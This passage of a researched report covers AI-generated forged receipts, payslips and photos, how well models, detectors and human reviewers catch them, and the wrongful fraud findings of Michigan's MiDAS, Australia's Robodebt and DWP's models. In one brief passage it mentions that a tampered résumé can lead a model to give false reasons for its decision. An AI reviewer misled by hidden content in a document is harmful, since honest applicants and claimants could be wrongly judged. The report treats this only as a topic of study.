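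The reviewers received no genuine files, so the experiment doesn't measure their false-alarm rate. The forgers left all amounts unchanged, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the reviewers would have noticed an inflated salary.

One contributor to *Expenses fraud*, an article from ICAEW, a British accountants' body, has yet to see an AI-made receipt that would fool them. But a reviewer who had mistaken a fake for a real receipt might well believe the same.

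### Models and forensic software

Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four vision-language models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None flagged any of the 200 real photos, though with a sample of that size the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The models missed 56% of the AI-made pictures and caught only 6% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

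Adding a second model would help less than an insurer might expect, because the models tended to miss the same pictures. All four missed the same 39% of AI-made pictures, whereas four independent checks with the same average success rate would all miss only about 10%. The models' stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it rated it 7. Three detectors built to find AI-made images caught 0%, 1% and 9% of them, which was worse than the general models.

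Some models did much better in a test on receipts alone. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, asked five models to check the appearance, sums and factual details of 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 97% of the AI-made receipts and wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones. However, all the AI-made receipts came from one company's tools. They were also PNG files, while the real ones were JPEGs, so differences in compression may have made the task easier. None of these tests on documents and evidence photos used the leading models of late 2026.

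Detectors often fail on generators that were not in their training data. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, adjusted six existing detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5% of real images. The best one then caught 73% of AI-made versions of ordinary photos but only 59% of AI-made versions of photographed documents. For documents, it caught between 23% and 95%, depending on the generator and its settings.

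Fu and colleagues then trained a detector on photographed documents and tested it on fakes from 13 generators not used in its training. Its accuracy averaged 85% on sets that were half real and half fake, compared with 70% for the best existing detector. On edits by Google's Nano-Banana-2, its accuracy was 61%. When the same generator edited documents that were digital from the start, as many payslips are, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

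Software that looks for altered areas within a document has a similar weakness. Researchers often report its performance as an AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen forged item above a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested detectors on receipts and forms with AI-altered numbers. The detector TruFor had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.96 on an older set of images, and DocTamper, a detector made for documents, fell from 0.98 to 0.56.

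*DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows why a detector with a good AUC may be of little practical use. Many of the 14 detectors tested gave forged areas higher scores than genuine ones, but the scores rarely passed the standard threshold for a warning. The threshold worked poorly because the altered area covered only 0.27% to 4.17% of the image in the document collections, compared with 10% to 30% in standard test collections of ordinary photos. Resetting the threshold with ten sample documents recovered 39% to 55% of the lost performance in the cases tested. An insurer would therefore need some known forgeries of its own before it could rely on such a detector.

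Developers sometimes report better results. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.8% accuracy on images by GPT-Image-2, but this figure does not separate missed forgeries from false alarms. According to *ForensicHub* (2025), DocTamper, the most widely used collection of altered documents, contains no unaltered ones, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms on whole documents. Commercial interests are another reason for caution, since Ren, an author of the receipt study and *DocForge-Bench*, works for Scam.ai, which sells document checks.

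Identity documents may be harder to fake than receipts. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image generators could imitate the look of an ID but not its structural and forensic features. This protects a landlord only if someone checks those features, and the finding does not cover real IDs edited by other means.

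### What the checks look for

The simplest check is to look at a file's metadata, which can show which program created the document and when, as Verisk explains. A payslip recently saved in a photo editor warrants a follow-up question. But forgers can easily get around metadata checks, as Milliman warns. Honest people also often change a file's metadata, for example by sending a photo through an app that strips it.

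Arithmetic was the main clue in the receipt study. Image generators draw plausible digits without calculating them, so the prices on a fake receipt may not add up to its subtotal. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged wrong sums in 97% of the AI-made receipts. Zhang and colleagues expect this clue to become less useful as generators improve, and they estimated the effect by ignoring flags based only on sums. Claude's F1, which combines the share of forgeries caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918 because many receipts also had other faults, such as implausible addresses.

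Genuine receipts can fail the same check if software misreads a number. Suppose a receipt lists ten prices and a total, and the software reads each number correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. It would read all eleven correctly about 80% of the time (0.98¹¹), so about one genuine receipt in five could appear to have a wrong sum.

Software can also compare an applicant's documents. This might have exposed more of the forgeries in the loan experiment, where reviewers noticed only 5 problems in 78 files whose numbers conflicted with another file. But honest applicants' documents can conflict too. Ren and colleagues point out that these applicants may have several accounts, a recent change of address or statements that hide different digits of the same number. The comparison would also miss a forger who used the same false number in every document.

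Layout checks compare a document with known examples or rules. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a type of ID that an authority issued only between 2008 and 2012. A later issue date on this ID would be strong evidence of forgery. An unfamiliar payslip layout is much weaker evidence, since a small employer may have designed its own.

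Image forensics can reveal traces of editing that the eye usually misses. In *Scanned documents forensics*, Gardella (2025) detected inserted characters using the slight colour distortions that a scanner leaves around printed text. Characters added to the file after scanning lack these distortions. If the forger changed the document before the scan, however, the altered characters would have them too.

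JPEG compression weakens image traces because it discards fine detail, where many of the traces are. For example, the system in *VeriOrigin* (2026) adds an invisible watermark to a genuine page so that software can later find any altered field. Its F1 for locating the altered area fell from 0.955 on clean files to 0.319 after JPEG compression at quality 90, a fairly mild setting. Taking a screenshot can also change a detector's result, according to *TextFake* (2026). Many claimants will compress or screenshot a document just to meet an upload form's size limit.

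A detector cannot tell an innocent edit, such as the sharpening described in section 1, from a dishonest one that leaves the same traces. An insurer also cannot rely on a model's explanation of what looks wrong. When traces are faint, models often give plausible reasons with no basis in the image, according to *DocShield* (2026). A claimant could have to answer questions about a font mismatch that does not exist.

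Searching for reused photos or invoice numbers avoids some of these problems, because a match points to a specific earlier claim. Verisk notes that a claimant who changes insurer may escape this check if the new insurer has no record of the earlier photos. A match also does not prove dishonesty, since two members of a household may photograph the same damage.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a check catches 90% of forged documents and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of 1,000 documents are forged, the check flags 18 forgeries and 49 genuine documents, so 27% of its flags are correct. If 12.5% are forged, the disputed figure for tenancy applications, it flags about 113 forgeries and 44 genuine documents, so 72% of its flags are correct.

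If b is the share of documents that are forged, c the share of forgeries caught and f the share of genuine documents wrongly flagged, then the share of flags that are correct is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). This equals one half when b = f / (c + f). For a check with these error rates, most flags are wrong when fewer than about 5.3% of documents are forged.

The table applies the results of the receipt study to 1,000 receipts, 20 of them forged. The human figures come from ratings of how realistic each receipt looked, which the researchers converted into verdicts.

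| Reviewer | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts flagged | Right flags per 1,000 | Wrong flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 19 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 16 | 23 |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 15 | 118 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 11 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 2 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 20 | 885 |

Claude had the highest accuracy in the study, where three quarters of the receipts were fake. If 2% were fake instead, it would catch about three more forgeries than Gemini but wrongly flag 46 more genuine receipts. These estimates are rough because the study had only 300 genuine receipts, so Claude's actual false-alarm rate could be from about 4% to 10%.

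A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose the 67 documents flagged in the 2% example went through another check with the same error rates, and the two checks made independent errors. About 16 forgeries and 2 or 3 genuine documents would still be flagged, so about 87% of the final flags would be right. However, the two checks together would miss about four forgeries, compared with two for the first check alone. In practice, a crumpled receipt or a bad scan may fail both checks, which would leave more honest people under suspicion.

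An insurer's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* describes a software company's system for screening receipts for an insurer. The system uses text extraction, image forensics and a language model to produce a risk score, which can lead to automatic approval, human review or rejection. SAS gives no error rates. If they matched those in the 2% example, an insurer that rejected claims on the score alone would turn away 49 honest people while stopping 18 forgeries.

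### Asking the issuer

An insurer could instead contact the issuer in those 67 cases. Ren and colleagues recommend getting independent evidence from the issuer when a financial decision depends on where a document came from. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) similarly advises people who receive an official notice to confirm it with the institution named on it.

If a hospital confirms a bill, the insurer knows that the bill matches the hospital's records, regardless of how the claimant's copy looks. The insurer still does not know whether the treatment was necessary or whether the hospital recorded it correctly. It also has to find the hospital's contact details independently, because the phone number on a forged bill may belong to the forger's friend.

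Some issuers have closed, keep poor records or never reply. Migrants may depend on employers and hospitals abroad that do not answer questions in a foreign language. A call can also harm the applicant, for example by revealing to their employer that they are looking for a new home or have claimed a benefit. If an insurer treats a missing reply as a failed check, it penalises honest claimants for the issuer's poor administration.

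### Bank and payroll connections

A bank connection lets a screening service receive an applicant's transactions directly from her bank, with her permission. A payroll connection does the same with records from her employer's payroll provider. Editing a PDF cannot change the data from either source.

A bank record proves that money reached an account, but it doesn't always show whether the money was pay, a loan or a transfer from a relative. The applicant may also have other accounts she hasn't connected. Payroll data is better evidence of a salary, but it doesn't show that the job will continue. Neither helps much with an insurance claim for a stolen bicycle, though a bank record might show that the claimant once paid a bicycle shop.

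Cash earners may have enough income for the rent but no deposits to show it. People without a bank account cannot use a bank connection. Recent migrants may have years of savings and earnings at a foreign bank that the service does not support. Small employers may not use a payroll provider that connects to the service.

Bank connections also reveal far more than a payslip does, including medical payments and donations. Although these connections are voluntary, an applicant competing for a flat may feel she has little choice but to agree. Separately, benefit agencies may have legal powers to get some bank data without the claimant's help.

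### Signed digital documents

An issuer can digitally sign a file. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the contents, then signs it with a key that only the issuer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes a salary from £2,000 to £3,000, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails.

A valid signature proves that the signed contents came from the holder of the key and have not changed, but not that they are true, so a dishonest employer could sign a false payslip. The software must also check exactly what the signature covers. Ren and colleagues cite security research showing that a PDF's internal structure can conceal changes, even in signed files.

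The signature can be checked only in the original digital file. If a claimant prints a signed statement and photographs it, the document is still genuine, but the insurer can't check the signature. People whose employers, doctors or landlords issue only paper documents never had a digital signature to submit. An insurer that treats unsigned documents as suspect would disadvantage these people for choices that others made.

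### Photos taken through an app

Some insurers could require claimants to photograph damage with the insurer's app, which would record the time and place and refuse older pictures from the phone. This would make it harder to submit a generated image or a photo from the internet. If the app works as intended, it proves that the phone's camera took a picture at the recorded time.

The picture may still show damage that the accident didn't cause. A claimant could photograph a neighbour's dented car of the same model, or an old dent on her own. The insurer would need the number plate, earlier photos or an inspection to connect the damage to her car and to the accident.

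An applicant may also photograph a document displayed on a screen. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) contains 497 photos of real receipts and 804 photos of receipts shown on phone or laptop screens. Researchers can use it to test whether software can tell the two apart under conditions it was not trained on. Receipts are useful for this because they show folds and wear like identity documents but are subject to fewer legal and privacy restrictions.

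App capture excludes people without a suitable phone, including burglary victims whose phones were stolen, and some disabled people may struggle to use it. It also comes too late for someone who has already thrown out rotten food or mopped up a flood.

### Image provenance standards

Provenance systems attach information about an image's origin when a device or program creates it. The C2PA standard, known to users as Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to the file, which can show how the image was made and edited. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in the image itself. A valid record that lists an image generator is strong evidence that software made the picture. A valid record from a camera supports the conclusion that the picture is a real photograph, but it could be a photograph of someone else's kitchen.

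A missing record means little because coverage is so limited. Tan and colleagues note that some commercial generators do not use these systems and that people can run open models without them. People can also remove a watermark without visibly changing the picture. Most honest claimants with older phones will have no record either, and others will lose theirs when they send the photo through a messaging app.

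A record of AI editing doesn't prove that a photo is forged, because a phone may use AI to brighten a genuine photo of a flooded cellar. An insurer can count a valid record of a photo's origin in a claimant's favour, but counting a missing record against them would penalise people whose phones are too old to create one.

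## Human review and people wrongly accused

Allianz, DWP and Nevada's employment department all say that a member of staff checks their software's output. How well this protects honest claimants depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time they have and how easily they can disagree with the software. In a randomised trial in Colorado, experienced staff worked just as well without the software. In Michigan, staff were involved in about 9,900 computer-prompted fraud findings that the state later reversed.

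### The Colorado trial

When someone claims unemployment benefits in Colorado, the claimant and the former employer each explain why the claimant left the job. If their accounts conflict or leave something out, an official called an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests software that drafts these questions.

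The software consisted of two language models. The first suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among them or wrote an instruction, the second model drafted questions, and the adjudicator edited the draft. Neither model recommended whether to pay the claimant. Both were small versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, because the agency would not let claimants' data leave its own secure computers.

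Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the software and two without, and each adjudicator switched conditions every week. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and judged which would be better to send. They did not know who or what had written each draft. Some pairs included the questions the agency had sent at the time, or a draft by the software alone.

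Reviewers preferred the software's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the agency's old questions 31% of the time. There were only 90 comparisons, and a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. All eight adjudicators called the software useful.

But across 750 comparisons of drafts from the trial itself, reviewers had no clear preference between drafts by staff who used the software and drafts by staff who did not. Staff who used it were an average of four seconds faster per claim, a difference that could easily be chance. Adjudicators said it helped them get through easy cases quickly, but on complex ones they spent the time they had saved on editing.

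The two results fit together because the adjudicators, even without help, did better than the agency had in the past. Reviewers comparing the adjudicators' unaided drafts with the old questions preferred the drafts 56% of the time and the old questions 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or taken more care because they were in a trial. An agency that looked only at its old records and a staff survey would have credited the software with an improvement that more time and attention might also have produced.

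The software may help weaker staff more. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Two people are too few to establish this, especially because the researchers grouped them by their answers to a survey after the trial.

The trial did not test manipulated claims, since nobody planted forged documents or hidden instructions in the files. The reviewers judged the questions, not whether claimants got the right decision. Good questions would still help an honest person whose document looks odd, because she could explain it before anyone refused her claim.

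### When the software is wrong

Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Adjudicators sent the software's draft unedited only 22% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the originals. However, people who improve a reasonable draft may still miss a serious error in a bad one. A stricter test would plant errors in some drafts and count how many the adjudicators caught.

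Magesh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people or software alone did better than the two together, particularly when people misjudged how much to trust the software. They also cite a randomised trial in which software engineers with AI assistance wrote code with more security flaws than those without it, yet were more confident that their code was secure. A claims handler who starts from a fluent AI summary could become overconfident in the same way, although checking a claim is a different task from writing code.

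None of the experiments on manipulated documents in earlier sections gave a human reviewer both a tampered file and a misleading AI output. Ren and colleagues gave loan reviewers forged files but no AI advice, and the reviewers missed most of the forgeries. Roy and colleagues showed that a tampered résumé can lead a model to give false reasons for its decision, but no one reviewed those reasons. To test whether claims handlers would notice the tampering, researchers could give some handlers a tampered file with the model's summary and others the file alone. They would also need to include genuine files that the model had wrongly flagged, because otherwise a handler who rejected every file would get a perfect score.

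Workplace rules can also make it easier to agree with software than to disagree. In Nevada, where officials have estimated that a review could take as little as three minutes, the department investigates whenever a referee rejects the draft's recommendation. CSG, a consulting company, advised Michigan to have an examiner review each fraud decision the state's computer recommended, but to require a manager's approval whenever the examiner disagreed, which would have given an examiner with a long queue a good reason to agree.

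### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency did not follow CSG's advice to have an examiner review every decision. In October 2013 it launched a system called MiDAS that could accuse people of fraud automatically. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules that the agency had written.

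When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If she missed the deadline, the rules treated her as having deliberately lied. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages to collect.

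Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, an examiner opened a fraud case after her former employer said she had quit. The agency sent a questionnaire to her online account, but she had stopped reading messages there because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later, the agency treated her failure to reply as fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Her silence was weak evidence of fraud, because an honest person who has found work has little reason to keep checking a benefits account.

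Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of fraud findings were wrong, but that rate covered only the first cases the state had re-examined. The Associated Press (2017) reported that at least 20,000 people were wrongly accused. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count, covering 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

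The agency itself later judged that 44% of the fraud findings the investigators had handled were wrong, which is unusually direct evidence about human review of fraud flags. The figure does not show how many errors the investigators prevented, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them. The court's account suggests that review failed to catch these errors because staff who decided fraud cases used the same rules as the computer, including the one about unanswered questionnaires, and someone who applies the same rule to the same file will usually reach the same answer.

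It could be hard even to tell whether a person had decided a case. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the records labelled the steps "batch", the system's word for an automatic change, and showed them happening within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone who mistakenly received $1,000 too much should have repaid $1,000, but with the fourfold penalty for fraud she owed $5,000.

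Appeals corrected few of these mistakes. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7%, ended in an appeal, and many claimants learned of the finding after the 30-day deadline had passed.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had found. The claimants' lawyer told Metro Times that many of the "abusive standards" continued, with people applying them instead. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions they reviewed, though appeals often bring out new facts and people are more likely to appeal bad decisions.

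The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, and WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases* reports that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people share it after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Cahoo and three others lost a separate claim against two agency supervisors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, an appeals court ruled that the supervisors were immune, partly because the four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money.

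Michigan now uses AI to process food aid applications. In Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), law professor Michele Gilman warned that reviewers will defer too much to such systems unless they know the systems' limits.

### Australia's Robodebt

Many of the claimants flagged in Michigan had at least been overpaid, but Australia's Robodebt scheme created apparent overpayments through the government's own arithmetic. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government spread people's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

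Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She truthfully reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her earnings were A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. The method worked only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. MiDAS made a similar mistake by spreading a claimant's earnings across the weeks of a quarter, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*.

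Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during one phase of the scheme. People reviewed some debts later, on appeal, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected the averaging method used to calculate them. Its decisions could help the people who appealed, but the government kept using the method for everyone else.

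Under Robodebt, claimants' own documents were often better evidence than income averaged from tax records. The government calculated the debts of about 202,000 people in the class action from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge treated that information as accurate and so thought their legal claims were weak. Distrusting every self-reported payslip and relying on tax records would have made Robodebt worse. But people who couldn't find their payslips had no easy way to disprove their averaged income.

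The government promised to cancel the unlawful debts and refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it agreed to pay another A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million more. The lawyers administering the settlement expect to start payments before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Objectors to the 2021 settlement described poverty, suicidal thoughts and shame at being labelled "welfare cheats". The 2026 judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

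### The UK's fraud models

Since May 2022, DWP's best-documented fraud model has used machine learning to score requests for Universal Credit advances for risk. New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, so many ask for an advance, which they repay from later payments. Staff review the high-scoring requests and either pay or ask for more information.

DWP has tried to stop staff from deferring to the model. According to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reviewers receive both high-risk requests and control cases. They do not see a risk score or know that the model made the referral, so they have no judgement from the model to follow, though they may still guess that a request is suspicious because it is in their queue. The control cases also let DWP compare the requests the model selects with ordinary ones.

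The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the model's savings at an estimated £4.4 million. The model is reportedly three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk claims, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. The share of referred people who have done nothing wrong depends on how often manual sampling finds a problem. If manual sampling found one in 5% of requests and the model in 15%, then 85% of the people the model referred would have done nothing wrong.

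Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal DWP analysis found "statistically significant" disparities of the kind mentioned in section 1, including by age and nationality, yet the department saw no immediate concern of unfair treatment. The National Audit Office, quoted in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, had earlier suggested that the age disparity arises because fraudsters tend to say they are over 25 to get a higher benefit. If so, honest people over 25 would face more checks because they resemble those fraudsters.

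IMA (2026), a UK body that monitors citizens' rights, examined confidential material and accepted DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The model could still produce disparities between nationalities if it uses other facts that differ between groups. Outsiders can't check because they can't see the material. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model was still in use and controversial in April 2026.

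A separate DWP unit, the Risk Review Team, uses data matching instead of the advances model and can affect people who already receive Universal Credit. By September 2022, DWP had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221, or about 4%. Some of the other 96% probably came from the organised gangs that targeted the benefit during the pandemic, but others may have belonged to people who were still waiting, could not produce the evidence or gave up. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents whose payments had stopped pending review, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria.

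In 2024, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, was preparing a possible court challenge over the advances model and the suspensions. It argued that DWP's secrecy and use of the tools might break data protection, human rights and equality law.

### Disputes over genuine papers

The three government systems accused people mostly because two sets of figures did not match. A forgery accusation raises a similar problem, because the reviewer may have only the file that the software flagged. Miss H had retyped her builder's quotes. Another employee looking at the Word file would have noticed the same odd formatting, but a call to the builder could have provided new information.

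The Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions show that wrongful flags happen in insurance and that some customers get them removed. They cannot show how often wrongful flags happen, because many people never complain and some who do have lied.

A wrongly flagged tenancy applicant is in a weaker position than a wrongly flagged insurance claimant. If a screening program labels her real payslip "edited", the landlord can let the flat to someone else that afternoon. Her employer may confirm the payslip a week later, but that is too late to get the flat, and she may never learn that the label was the reason she lost it. Such cases probably produce fewer formal complaints than insurance refusals, because the applicant has no policy to enforce and has to spend her time finding another flat.

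### Is stricter suspicion safer?

The case for checking more and paying later is serious. The National Audit Office concludes that preventing overpayments is the best way to get value for money. A fraudster with a false identity is hard to trace once the money has gone. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's auditor estimated the unemployment agency paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible, most of whose claims came under hurried pandemic rules. In the UK, the share of Universal Credit that DWP overpaid fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in a year when the department was expanding its checks.

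However, these totals leave out the harm to honest people whose payments are delayed. DWP reports 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion for 2024–25, an average of about £570 each. Suppose one in four flagged requests is fraudulent. Holding all four saves £570 and delays three honest people, so it does more good than harm only if the average harm to each of them is less than £190. If one honest person in a hundred lost a home because of the delay, and that cost her £20,000, the average harm would already be £200. The fraud rate and the harm are invented, but they show how a rare disaster can outweigh the saving on a small payment. For a large claim with strong evidence of forgery, the same calculation would favour holding the payment.

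Strict systems also turn away people who are confused. The share of Michigan's unemployed residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, though the state had also tightened eligibility rules two years before MiDAS began. According to Bridge Michigan, 78% of the state's improper denials in 2019 followed inadvertent errors by claimants, the highest rate in the country. Gilman argues that organised criminals account for the growth in real fraud, while government systems have disproportionately targeted vulnerable people. A gang can alter a rejected claim and send it again, as the group behind the £54 million Universal Credit fraud did, whereas an honest person has only their true documents to submit.

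Strictness doesn't always save the government money either. Early estimates suggested that Robodebt would save A$1.5 billion. Before the 2026 settlement, the Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

An agency can investigate a doubtful document without putting the whole burden on the claimant. It could pay part of an urgent claim while it contacts the employer, or tell the claimant exactly which figure looks wrong and let her answer by phone. If she doesn't reply, staff could try another address before making a decision. That would have helped Mendyk, whose questionnaire went to a house she had already left.

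## What the law asks of claimants and applicants

The consequences of submitting a false document depend mostly on what the person knew and whether the falsehood mattered. An insurance claimant can forfeit money she was owed, a benefit claimant may face prosecution as well as repayment, and a tenant may lose her home. No reported UK or US judgment appears to deal with hidden instructions to an AI system in an insurance claim, benefit claim or tenancy application, so courts would have to apply older rules.

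### Fraudulent insurance claims

Under section 12 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer does not have to pay a fraudulent claim and can recover any money already paid on it. The insurer can also end the policy from the date of the fraudulent act and keep the premiums, though it must still cover earlier losses. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a policyholder who makes a genuine claim in January and adds an invented item in March, which allows the insurer to end her cover from March.

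She also loses the genuine part of the claim. The burglary victim in the section on economic models, who lost £1,000 and dishonestly claimed £1,500, would get nothing.

The Act leaves the definition of fraud to the courts. According to Lexis+, a legal reference service, a false statement is fraudulent in civil law if the person knew it was false, did not believe it was true or did not care whether it was true. An honest belief is a defence even if it was careless. In the High Court case *Malhotra Leisure Limited v Aviva Insurance Limited* (2025), Aviva had refused to pay for a flood at a Newcastle hotel, alleging that the owners caused it. The hotel group's chairman had supplied a reopening date without checking it. The judge considered this careless but rejected all of Aviva's fraud allegations.

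### A lie that makes no difference

The UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016) concerned a cargo ship whose engine room flooded. One of the ship's managers, Chris Kornet, told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had reported an alarm sounding at noon. He thought this was plausible, but nobody had told him about an alarm. He wanted faster payment and less attention on the ship's condition.

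The trial judge found that the insurers owed €3.24 million whether or not the alarm had sounded, but he reluctantly ruled that the owners lost all of it because of the lie. The Supreme Court reversed that result by four votes to one.

Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, called this kind of falsehood a collateral lie, where "the lie is dishonest, but the claim is not". He reasoned that an insurer becomes liable as soon as an insured loss happens, so forfeiture takes away a right the claimant already has. A claimant who exaggerates loses the honest part of the claim along with the rest because she is trying to get more than she is owed, whereas one who tells a collateral lie is seeking only what she is owed.

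The insurers argued that a lie should count against a claimant if it would have made the claim look stronger when it was told. Roughly that test applies when someone buys a policy, because a lie can affect the insurer's decision whether to offer cover, but the insurer has no such choice once a loss has happened. The majority therefore asked whether the lie affected the claimant's right to payment on the true facts, even if those facts emerged only at trial.

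Lord Hughes added that losing a valid claim over a collateral lie would be disproportionate, because people caught in such lies already suffer in other ways. Courts may disbelieve them when they tell the truth and order them to pay costs, and they may struggle to get insurance later.

Lord Mance dissented, calling the majority's approach "a charter for untruth". He argued that people usually lie because they fear their claim is weak, and that insurers settle most claims without a trial. If a lie succeeds, nobody may ever learn whether the claim was good. If it fails, the majority's rule still lets the claimant recover whatever she was owed. He also found the rule inconsistent, because if hindsight can excuse an unnecessary lie, it should equally save the true part of an exaggerated claim.

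His concern about settlement applies more strongly to small claims that software pays within minutes than to a claim for a ship, because a dispute over AUD 250 of spoiled food will not go to trial. But an insurer can apply a forfeiture rule only to lies it discovers. In those cases, the majority's rule protects someone who can prove her loss by other means, while someone whose only evidence was the lie will probably lose under either rule.

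Neither side had good evidence about deterrence. Lord Sumption accepted that courts can rarely measure how a rule affects behaviour, and Lord Toulson doubted that the judgment would encourage people with valid claims to lie.

### Policies that go further

Insurers can try to restore the stricter rule through the wording of their policies. Aviva's policy for the Newcastle hotel allowed it to refuse a claim "supported by a false statement or fraudulent means". The High Court thought a policy would need very clear words to let an insurer refuse a claim over any false statement, however trivial. Without such words, the insurer can refuse the claim only if the lie relates directly to it, was meant to improve the claimant's prospects and could have improved them more than insignificantly.

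7KBW, the chambers of the hotel's barristers, describes this guidance as obiter, meaning that later courts need not follow it because the decision did not depend on it. The degree of improvement required is also slightly uncertain, because Lord Mance had suggested raising it to "significant".

Consumers may have more protection than a hotel company. Section 15 of the Insurance Act cancels any term that leaves a consumer worse off than the Act's rules on fraudulent claims. Those rules rely on the common law, under which a collateral lie no longer forfeits the claim, so a home insurer's stricter clause may be void. This is an inference from the Act and *Versloot*. The hotel case did not settle the question because it concerned a business policy.

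US policies often go much further. Debevoise gives typical wording that voids the entire policy if the policyholder intentionally misrepresents a material fact or commits fraud in connection with a claim. US courts have generally judged whether a fact is material by its possible effect on the insurer's investigation.

The UK Supreme Court discussed several of these cases. In *Long v Insurance Company of North America* (1982), a man whose house burned down had falsely denied moving his furniture out shortly before the fire. The court ruled for the insurer without deciding whether he had arranged the fire. In *Fine v Bellefonte* (1984), another court held that a false answer could be material even if its subject later proved irrelevant to the cause of the loss. Under that approach, the shipowners might well have lost their claim because of Kornet's lie. The rule varies by state, and some states,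 including Texas, have overridden these decisions by statute.

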